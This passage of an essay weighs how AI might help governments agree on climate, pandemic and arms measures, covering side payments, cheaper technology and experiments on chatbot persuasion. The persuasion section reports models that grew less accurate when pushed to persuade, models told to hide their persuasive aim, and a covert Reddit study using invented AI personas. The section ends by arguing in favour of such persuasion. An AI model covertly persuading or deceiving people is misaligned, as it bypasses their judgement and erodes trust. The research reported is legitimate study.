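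Germany made larger payments to end its use of coal. Laws passed in 2020 set a 2038 deadline and promised up to €40 billion for coal regions. The government also agreed to pay €4.35 billion to RWE and LEAG, the two main companies that burn lignite, an especially dirty coal. Critics said this was too much, because rising carbon prices would have forced many of the plants to close anyway. The companies knew more about their own prospects than the government did, and there was little competition because there were only two of them.

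For hard coal, the German government held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept to close their plants. In the first auction, in 2020, owners agreed to close about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for an average of roughly €66,000 per megawatt, although the government would have paid up to €165,000. The winners included Moorburg, a Hamburg plant that had run for only about five years. An AI that could accurately forecast each plant's profits might have saved the government money on lignite, where an auction would not have worked well.

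Germany could also tax its citizens to pay for the deal, which kept them from free riding on each other's contributions. There is no world government to do this for a global coal exit.

### Trading pathogens for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement depends on a package deal that governments have not yet completed. Countries that discover a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence. In return, participating manufacturers would make some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO in a pandemic, with a target of 20% of their production, at least half of it free. Developing countries remember that early in the Covid-19 pandemic they could not get vaccines even for health workers, because wealthy countries had bought the supply.

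Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex that sets out the terms. According to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026), they extended the talks to May 2027, with the option of an earlier special session.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. African countries would let the country or region that supplied a pathogen keep control of the samples and data, and would require users to accept binding obligations before gaining access. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both proposals include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, binding contracts, and permanent identifiers that link a sample to its genetic sequence. An AI could probably draft a workable technical system from these shared elements.

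The harder question is when companies should owe something in return. More than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system. The EU's chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Indonesia answered that it is normal to want to know what each side has promised.

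An adviser could estimate how much a particular contract would delay research, and might find one that hardly delayed it. It could also suggest a different basis for the deal. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that controlling access to pathogens gives countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He proposes enforcing the obligations when governments authorise and buy the finished products. This would spare scientists most of the paperwork, but the governments with the largest markets would have to impose the obligations on manufacturers. The United States, where many of the largest manufacturers are based, left the WHO in January 2026.

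Not all developing countries accept that their leverage is weak. According to Cullinan, Pakistan said at the November round that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Better evidence about where companies get their data could show which side is right. If Love is right, that evidence would weaken the developing countries' bargaining position, so they might not welcome it.

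Even the technical disputes are partly about what countries owe each other. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that negotiators now broadly agree to identify potential pandemic pathogens using both a list and scientific criteria. But some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause smaller outbreaks, without promising to share products during those outbreaks. Many countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people. One delegate from a developing country said their country would not accept a duty to share pathogens while developed countries resisted contracts and early benefits.

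| Dispute | What an adviser could help settle | What governments would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens the system covers | Which ones could cause a pandemic | Whether companies owe benefits in smaller outbreaks |
| When countries must report a discovery | How dangerous the discovery is | Whether to accept a legal deadline |
| Where samples and data are kept | How to trace them without slowing research | Who controls access |
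| When contracts apply | How much each version would cost or delay research | Who bears that cost |

The countries may be able to settle these remaining choices because they have different priorities. The EU might accept earlier contracts for large manufacturers if small firms and academic researchers were exempt, and African countries might accept more open databases if vaccine supplies were guaranteed. An AI could test thousands of such combinations before the next round.

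The guarantee is the weakest part of any such bargain. A contract binds the manufacturer, but its host government can still stop the shipment. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine to Australia, and India held back exports as its own cases rose. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that the African Group wants benefit-sharing to be working before a crisis escalates. An AI adviser could help by planning vaccine factories in several regions, so that fewer countries would rely on another government's promise to let doses leave during a pandemic. Somebody would still have to pay to keep those factories ready between pandemics.

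## When cheaper technology makes agreement unnecessary

A side payment compensates people for what a measure costs them. Cheaper technology reduces the cost itself, and if the cost falls far enough, nobody needs compensation. This possibility is the strongest argument against the claim that political obstacles would survive superhuman AI. If an AI invented a better battery and people bought it because it saved them money, the AI would not have to persuade any senators.

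### How contributions add up

How far cheaper technology can replace an agreement depends partly on how countries' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that efforts add up. With a summed good, such as cutting emissions, every contribution counts. With a best-shot good, only the largest counts, and with a weakest-link good, only the smallest. A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good if each landowner builds one section, because the sea comes in over the lowest section. Barrett has applied similar categories to dangers that cross borders.

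Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one successful mission protects everyone. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that a single country would have enough reason to pay for it. Suppose an asteroid would do $100 billion of damage to the United States and less to any other country. If a mission cost $150 billion, the United States would want partners. If AI cut the cost to $80 billion, the United States would gain by acting alone, so nobody would need a treaty.

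Countries may still try to free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that players in laboratory games free rode most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link goods, as theory predicts. Once one player has paid for the best shot, nobody else's money adds anything, so two countries that could each afford the mission might each wait for the other to pay. They probably wouldn't wait long if an asteroid were on its way, but they might if the danger were slower or less certain.

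Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Suppose ten countries each need a campaign costing 10. Eradication is worth 30 to each of nine countries but only 4 to the tenth, which has more urgent problems. The tenth won't run its campaign unless the others pay it more than 6. If AI cut the cost to 5, slightly more than 1 would be enough. If AI cut it to 3, the tenth country would act without any payment. A moderate saving therefore makes eradication easier, although it can reduce the number of countries that join a climate treaty.

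Technology helped eradicate smallpox in this way. Health workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap forked needle that let them vaccinate about four times as many people from each vial. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Polio vaccine is cheap too, and governments hoped to eradicate the disease by 2000, but the virus was still paralysing children in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Fighting, restrictions on door-to-door vaccination and distrust of vaccinators have kept it spreading, and a cheaper dose would not remove those obstacles.

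Laboratory safety also depends heavily on the least careful laboratories, since one leak could start a pandemic. AI could make both good containment and dangerous research cheaper. If 100 laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 9.5%. If better equipment halved the risk at each laboratory but lower costs increased the number of laboratories to 1,000, the chance would rise to 39%.

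### How governments saved the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. This layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry fought wider limits. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely.

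British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont accepted the case for international limits and said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988, and DuPont promised later that month to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. The ozone layer should almost fully recover by the middle of this century, according to *Montreal protocol 1987*.

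Technology contributed a lot to the Montreal Protocol's success, because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals kept the cost low. In 1988 the US government estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefit would be $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. These figures are very uncertain, but the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the true benefit had been a tenth as large.

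But the substitutes were not ready when governments signed. DuPont had stopped researching them when it expected no regulation and resumed when regulation looked likely, so the policy helped produce the technology that made it cheap. DuPont also had a commercial reason to want a treaty, since rules that applied only in America would have helped its foreign competitors.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, because the substitutes initially cost more than CFCs. China and India stayed out until richer countries promised to help pay for the change. The resulting Multilateral Fund dates from 1991, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, and has since spent more than $4 billion. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not simply move there and export to members. Nobody can precisely separate the effects of the payments and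 the trade restrictions, because countries faced both at once. Technology and self-interest may have been enough to persuade the United States to join, but probably not China or India.

Even then, some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. An AI-designed substitute that was cheaper than CFCs from the start would have given producers little reason to cheat and left little need for the fund.

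Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to amend the protocol to phase down HFCs too. The amendment could reduce warming in 2100 by about 0.5°C, and it again ties developing countries' obligations to support from the fund, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*.

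The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, five more than it needed with 96 senators voting. It was the first global climate agreement the Senate had approved since 1992, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions*. Staying out would eventually have stopped American companies from trading HFCs with member countries. Deseret News' *United States to phase down super pollutants* reports that the lead sponsor was a Republican, John Neely Kennedy of Louisiana, and that supporters expected as many as 33,000 new jobs and $4.8 billion in extra exports. Honeywell makes one of the HFC substitutes in Louisiana. Congress had already passed a law in 2020 requiring the same kind of HFC cuts at home, so ratification added few new obligations.

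An AI optimist would hope to repeat this success with carbon dioxide. But a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from making the substitutes too. By contrast, a coal company can't easily start making solar panels, and its mines lose value if other companies do.

### Cheap clean power

Solar and wind power offer a good test because their costs have already fallen so far. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, calculated that electricity from new solar farms cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, and electricity from new onshore wind farms 71% less. Large batteries cost about 95% less. More than 90% of new large renewable projects supplied power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could. The world added a record 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity that year. No treaty set this amount, though German and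 Chinese subsidies had helped bring the costs down.

Emissions have barely responded to cheaper technology so far. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by about 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict reduced oil use. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range of the estimate as a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in global energy demand. Their annual growth would have to be 50% larger to meet all of it, and larger still to displace fossil fuels.

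In 2023 governments agreed to triple renewable capacity by 2030, to about 11,500 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's *Renewable electricity*. EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026) reports that the agency now expects a shortfall. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts that could return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot.

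| Measure | Goal or cut needed | Current forecast or pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable capacity in 2030 | 11,500 GW | 9,710 GW |
| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 to 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions, 2025 to 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Even those pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming, and current policies to 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

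One reason is that new clean power competes with old plants as well as new ones. Suppose the owner of an existing coal plant spends $30 on fuel and staff for each megawatt-hour of electricity. The owner has already paid for the plant, so will keep it running as long as the electricity sells for more than $30. New solar power costs $44 per megawatt-hour on average. Power from solar farms with enough batteries to supply it almost around the clock costs just under $85, even at good sites. Dardour and colleagues expect that cost to fall by about 40% by 2035, to roughly $51. An AI that brought it below $30 would make the coal plant unprofitable without any climate policy, unless a long-term contract or a friendly government protected the owner.

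New projects also need a connection to the grid. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and large users such as data centres, are waiting for one, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Planning and building new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 5 for a solar or wind farm. Solar power in the United States and Germany costs nearly twice as much as in China, partly because of delays over permits and connections, which cheaper panels would not shorten.

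AI could help with the grid itself. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines could connect 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects. Technologies such as sensors that show how much power a line can safely carry could provide 450 to 700 gigawatts of that, and AI might improve on these technologies. The rest would come from contracts that let a project connect sooner if it agrees to produce or use less power when the grid is full. Regulators have to allow such contracts, and grid companies have to offer them.

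Governments can also withdraw their support. In July 2025 the US Congress voted to end tax credits for new wind and solar farms years ahead of schedule. A month later, the Trump administration halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm about 80% complete, until a judge let it resume. The IEA roughly halved its forecast for American renewables that autumn. *US Renewable Energy Market to Add 314 GW by 2031* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA has since raised the forecast by 40% because of solar power and demand from data centres. That would bring it to about 70% of its earlier level, though the two forecasts cover different years. So low costs and rising demand made up for part of the lost support.

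China's support matters even more because China builds most of the world's new solar and wind capacity. In June 2025 it stopped guaranteeing fixed prices for new projects. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a 55% fall in solar installations. Much of that fall probably happened because developers had rushed to finish projects before the change.

As clean industries grow, they become lobbies too. The political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that governments should support clean industries before putting a price on carbon, because the industries will then help defend the price. A battery factory can matter as much to voters in a marginal seat as a coal mine. In 2025, 21 Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote in defence of the energy tax credits. Nearly all of them still voted for the bill that cut the credits,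 but the industry's allies in the Senate won developers more time to start building and removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar. If AI made clean power cheaper, this lobby would grow faster, and its opponents would have less money to spend.

### Vaccines in less than a year

Inventing a vaccine is close to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success can protect people everywhere. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. On 8 December, Britain became the first country to give people a fully tested vaccine outside a trial, using the one developed by Pfizer and BioNTech. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only the two days spent on design. AI could save much more time by shortening trials or speeding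 up manufacturing.

Vaccine doses are not a public good, because only one person can use each dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the year after that first British dose. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the usual number, then ran it again without vaccines. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as the WHO wanted. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick simulated sharing doses among countries according to need instead of wealth, and estimated that this would have saved 1.3 million lives in 2021.

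Estimates like these depend on assumptions about what people would have done without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would not have become more cautious. John Ioannidis and colleagues used a different method, multiplying estimated infections by death rates and by the protection vaccines gave. They concluded in 2025 that vaccines had saved only about 2.5 million lives by late 2024.

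Many people also went unvaccinated where doses were free and plentiful. KFF, an American health research organisation, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 adult deaths in the United States between June 2021 and March 2022. It counted deaths among unvaccinated adults and subtracted those that would probably have happened even with a vaccine. Not all of these people had refused vaccination. Some would have struggled to get time off work, for example.

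Better technology could reduce both losses. If small factories could make a vaccine that needed no refrigeration, poorer countries would depend less on other governments' exports. A nasal spray vaccine with few side effects might persuade people who dislike needles, but it would be less likely to persuade those who distrust the government that recommends it.

### Cleaner air without a treaty

Some protection against pandemics could spread without agreement between governments. Ultraviolet lamps and air filters can remove viruses from indoor air, including viruses that nobody has identified yet. Suppose a firm loses $30,000 a year because its staff catch colds and flu at work, and lamps would prevent a fifth of those infections. The lamps would save the firm $6,000 a year and its employees' families another $5,000. If they cost $8,000 a year, the firm won't buy them, although they are worth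 $11,000 in total. If AI cut the cost to $4,000, the firm would buy them for its own benefit and protect the families too.

This also avoids the problem that voters don't reward politicians for preparing, because the firm benefits every winter whether or not a pandemic comes. But the lamps would have to work well outside the laboratory. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs, and ultraviolet lamps cut the share infected from 35% to 9.5%. A more recent trial in four Australian care homes found a much smaller reduction in respiratory infections, and the reduction on its main measure could have been due to chance. People also infect each other at home and on buses, so stopping an outbreak might require lamps in a great many places. Schools would still need public money for them.

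### Why cheaper weapons don't bring peace

Cheaper technology is less likely to make arms control agreements unnecessary, because it makes weapons cheaper too. A firm that installs an air filter also protects its visitors, whereas a state that builds a new missile makes its rival less safe. If AI halved the cost of missiles, two rivals could each buy twice as many for the same money, and neither would be more secure.

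AI could help if it made defence cheaper than attack. In recent wars, defenders have sometimes fired interceptors costing millions of dollars at drones costing tens of thousands, and a cheap interceptor would remove the attacker's cost advantage. A reliable shield against nuclear missiles would be more dangerous, because its owner might feel safe enough to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly for that reason. But states can make some weapons safer without a treaty. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with locks that block their use without a code, which protects its rivals too.

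Biology has a similar problem, since tools that help design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check. AI could make the checks so cheap that even a careless company would have little reason to skip them. It could also help make DNA synthesisers so cheap that an attacker could buy one instead of ordering from a company.

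## Using AI persuasion to win support

Arms limits, carbon prices and pandemic budgets will still need people's consent, however cheap technology becomes. If voters or leaders refuse, an AI could try to change their minds. Unlike advice, which succeeds if a minister understands the options, persuasion succeeds only if the minister picks a particular one.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Researchers used to think it was extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. Early evidence that AI could shift stubborn beliefs came from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024. About 2,200 Americans each talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model answered their own evidence with facts. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

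Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, then rated the statements again. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points more than a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Giving models personal details about the listener added less than one point. A month later, about 40% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained.

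The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and rated 81% accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

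However, lying does not seem to make AI more persuasive. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. Rand, who also worked on this study, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model starts "grasping at straws" when it runs out of good evidence. An honest AI might therefore persuade people about as well as a dishonest one on topics where it has plenty of true things to say, such as pandemics or climate change.

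Voters seem harder to persuade when they already know the choice well. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, in which 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Scientific American reports that the model moved them by a couple of points, a small effect but larger than a typical campaign advertisement's. The effects were larger among voters in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. AI might likewise win more support for an unfamiliar proposal, such as a pandemic fund, than for a carbon tax that the parties have fought over for years.

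AI can also be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did worse than the debaters.

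The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage evidently came from the amount of information it supplied, and there may be a limit to how much a listener can absorb. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only about three points to its effect, though better training methods could add more.

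### Opinions and signatures

Changing people's opinions achieves little if they then do nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. One petition called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war, and another opposed banks' financing of the climate crisis. In the first experiment, which included these two petitions, the AI's attempts at persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject. In the second, the increase was 19.7 points.

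The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how to act was better at getting them to sign. Across models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. With only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

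Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. This could matter for carbon pricing, where the many people who would benefit from a policy have little reason to organise. An AI that got a million mild supporters to write to their senators would address that problem directly. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiment does not show whether AI could get people to keep up a campaign for years.

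### Trials on climate and vaccines

Trials closer to catastrophe prevention have had weaker results. The most encouraging is *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, in which Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their main reservation about climate change and had an AI address it. Among the 1,947 people who gave a reservation, those who discussed it with the AI became less convinced of it and more willing to make sacrifices for the climate. Between 35% and 40% of the effect lasted a month. But Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports that an Australian team found only small and inconsistent effects on climate sceptics, which had disappeared after two weeks.

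Support for particular policies has been harder to raise. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) studied 1,201 people who already worried about climate change and gave some of them a chatbot that suggested useful changes they could make. Compared with searching the web, the chatbot increased their intention to make such changes, but not their support for climate policies. Most of them probably supported those policies already, and the chatbot was meant to discuss personal choices rather than argue for laws. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read AI-written letters from an imaginary child or stranger living in the future. The letters raised support for climate policies no more than a factual report did.

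The evidence that chatbots can persuade people to vaccinate is mixed. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a trial in which a three-minute chat made parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Ordinary public health materials did at least as well, and only the materials still had an effect after 45 days. Trials in China have reported that chatbots increased actual uptake of the pneumococcal vaccine.

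These results look weaker partly because some of the trials compared AI with a good leaflet or report, whereas the large political experiments compared it with no argument at all. A health ministry has to compare AI with leaflets, because it can already print them. None of these trials tested whether AI could change the mind of a minister, legislator or diplomat.

### From a conversation to a vote

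Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to an AI. A real campaign would have to find people willing to discuss the subject with one for ten minutes, and its effect would fade while opponents ran their own campaigns. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points, the campaign reaches 20% of the public, and 40% of the effect lasts. Average opinion would then shift by 10 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.8 points.

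| Hypothetical campaign | Shift in those reached (points) | Share of public reached | Share of effect remaining | Overall shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 20% | 40% | 0.8 |
| The same, but many months later | 10 | 20% | 14% | 0.3 |
| Vote held before the effect fades | 10 | 20% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Conversations reach most of the public | 10 | 80% | 40% | 3.2 |

The 14% in the second row comes from the longest follow-up so far. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their debating experiments after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

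Even a small shift can decide a close vote. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a law to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 51.6% to 48.4%, so it would have passed if slightly more than 1.6% of voters had switched sides. Generously assuming that each one-point shift in opinion moves the vote by one point, the campaign in the third row would have been enough. But a carbon price has to survive later elections, and by then most of the campaign's effect would have faded.

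Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. If someone talked to an AI every month, each conversation added 10 points and 40% of the total survived until the next, the effect would eventually vary between about 7 points just before each conversation and 17 points just after. But the tenth conversation would probably add less than the first. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, so a company that built persuasion into its chatbot would already have an audience. Its users would have come for help with something else, and many would object if they found out it was trying to persuade them.

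### Whether voters are the obstacle

Most people already say they want more action on climate change. In its 2021 and 2022 World Poll, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said they would, and 89% wanted their government to do more. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, found majority support for climate policies in every country, with average support of 72%.

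Surveys may overstate support for climate policy, because people can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything. Washington State's voters twice rejected a carbon price on the ballot. Survey answers are still some evidence of what people will do. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they would not.

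People also underestimate how willing others are to contribute. Gallup's respondents guessed, on average, that 43% of their compatriots would contribute, 26 percentage points below the true figure. Willingness to contribute was 0.46 percentage points higher for each extra point people expected of others. If that link were entirely causal, correcting the underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points.

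A direct test suggests this is far too hopeful. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many people in their country believed that humans cause climate change. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect, apart from perhaps making them slightly more willing to voice their opinion. Learning that others would pay might have more effect than learning that they agree about the science, but this experiment did not test that.

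Leaders may be a better audience because a politician's job depends on what other people want. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, asked 191 people at the 2024 assembly to guess the share of the world's population who would give 1% of their income. Their average guess was 37%, even lower than the public's. The attendees included at least 24 active negotiators, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*.

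Correcting politicians' mistakes about their constituents' opinions can change how those politicians vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a tax rebate and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 American legislators information on their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it, and their beliefs became no more accurate. An AI assistant could help by mentioning the poll results while a legislator was deciding how to vote. This use of AI is promising because it needs only accurate polling and doesn't depend on clever arguments.

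Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion matters once politicians know it. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy. After accounting for the preferences of rich people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of those proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time.

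The reply weakens the claim that the rich decide everything, but it doesn't show that governments do what most people want. Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time. If that is right, an AI that raised support for a measure from 70% to 75% might achieve very little. It could achieve more by persuading supporters to choose candidates based on the issue, since politicians can safely ignore a preference that doesn't affect whether they are re-elected.

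### Understanding and still refusing

Persuasion works best on people who withhold support because they are mistaken. Suppose an oil exporter believes that a faster move away from oil would cost it $50 billion a year and spare it $10 billion in climate damage. If the move would actually spare it $60 billion, an AI that proves this gives the exporter a selfish reason to change its policy. But if the $10 billion estimate is correct, the exporter already understands its interests, and an honest AI can't tell it otherwise.

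A senator from a coal state might accept everything an AI tells her about carbon pricing and still vote against it, because she would lose her seat if she supported it. The AI would do better to persuade her voters or find a way to compensate the miners.

However, leaders do not act only on narrow interests, and an argument or a story can change how much they care about a danger. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed the INF Treaty. The film was at most one influence among many. Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, and in the same diary entry he also took the film as a reason to maintain a strong deterrent. The treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it.

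### Persuading people for their own safety

Even if AI could win support for a measure that saves lives, some ways of winning it would be wrong. One concern is consent. People who know that an AI is being used to change their minds can refuse to talk to it or treat its arguments with caution. In the petition experiments, the models were instructed to hide this aim. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, but a political campaign would have little reason to do so.

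Being open about AI persuasion makes it less effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of 3,208 Americans that AI models can be told to persuade and may present evidence selectively. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about half. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. In the starting example above, such a warning would cut the overall shift from 0.8 points to 0.4. A notice that said only that the speaker was an AI might reduce the effect much less, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found messages were no less persuasive when labelled as AI-generated.

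The second concern is manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons. Making false claims clearly counts, and listeners can't protect themselves well against it. In the debating experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. It is less clear whether overwhelming people with true claims is manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid replies may have given people less chance to think of objections. An AI that gave people time to think might be fairer, but it would lose much of its advantage over human experts.

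Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An AI that openly gave true reasons for a vaccine would clearly be allowed. One that tricked people into having a safe vaccine might also escape the ban, because significant harm would be hard to show, but there would still be an ethical objection to deceiving them.

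Deception can also destroy trust that a government will need later. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. After the public found out, child vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to other districts, according to estimates by Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann. Covert AI persuasion has also been exposed. In 2025 moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members were furious, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

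Supporters of AI persuasion reply that keeping quiet also leads to deaths. KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented 234,000 American deaths from Covid-19. If conversations with an AI had persuaded 2% of those 234,000 people to be vaccinated in time, about 4,700 of them would have lived. A health service that had true and persuasive arguments but refused to use them would share some responsibility for those deaths. Others would use persuasion against vaccines even if the health service didn't use it to promote them.

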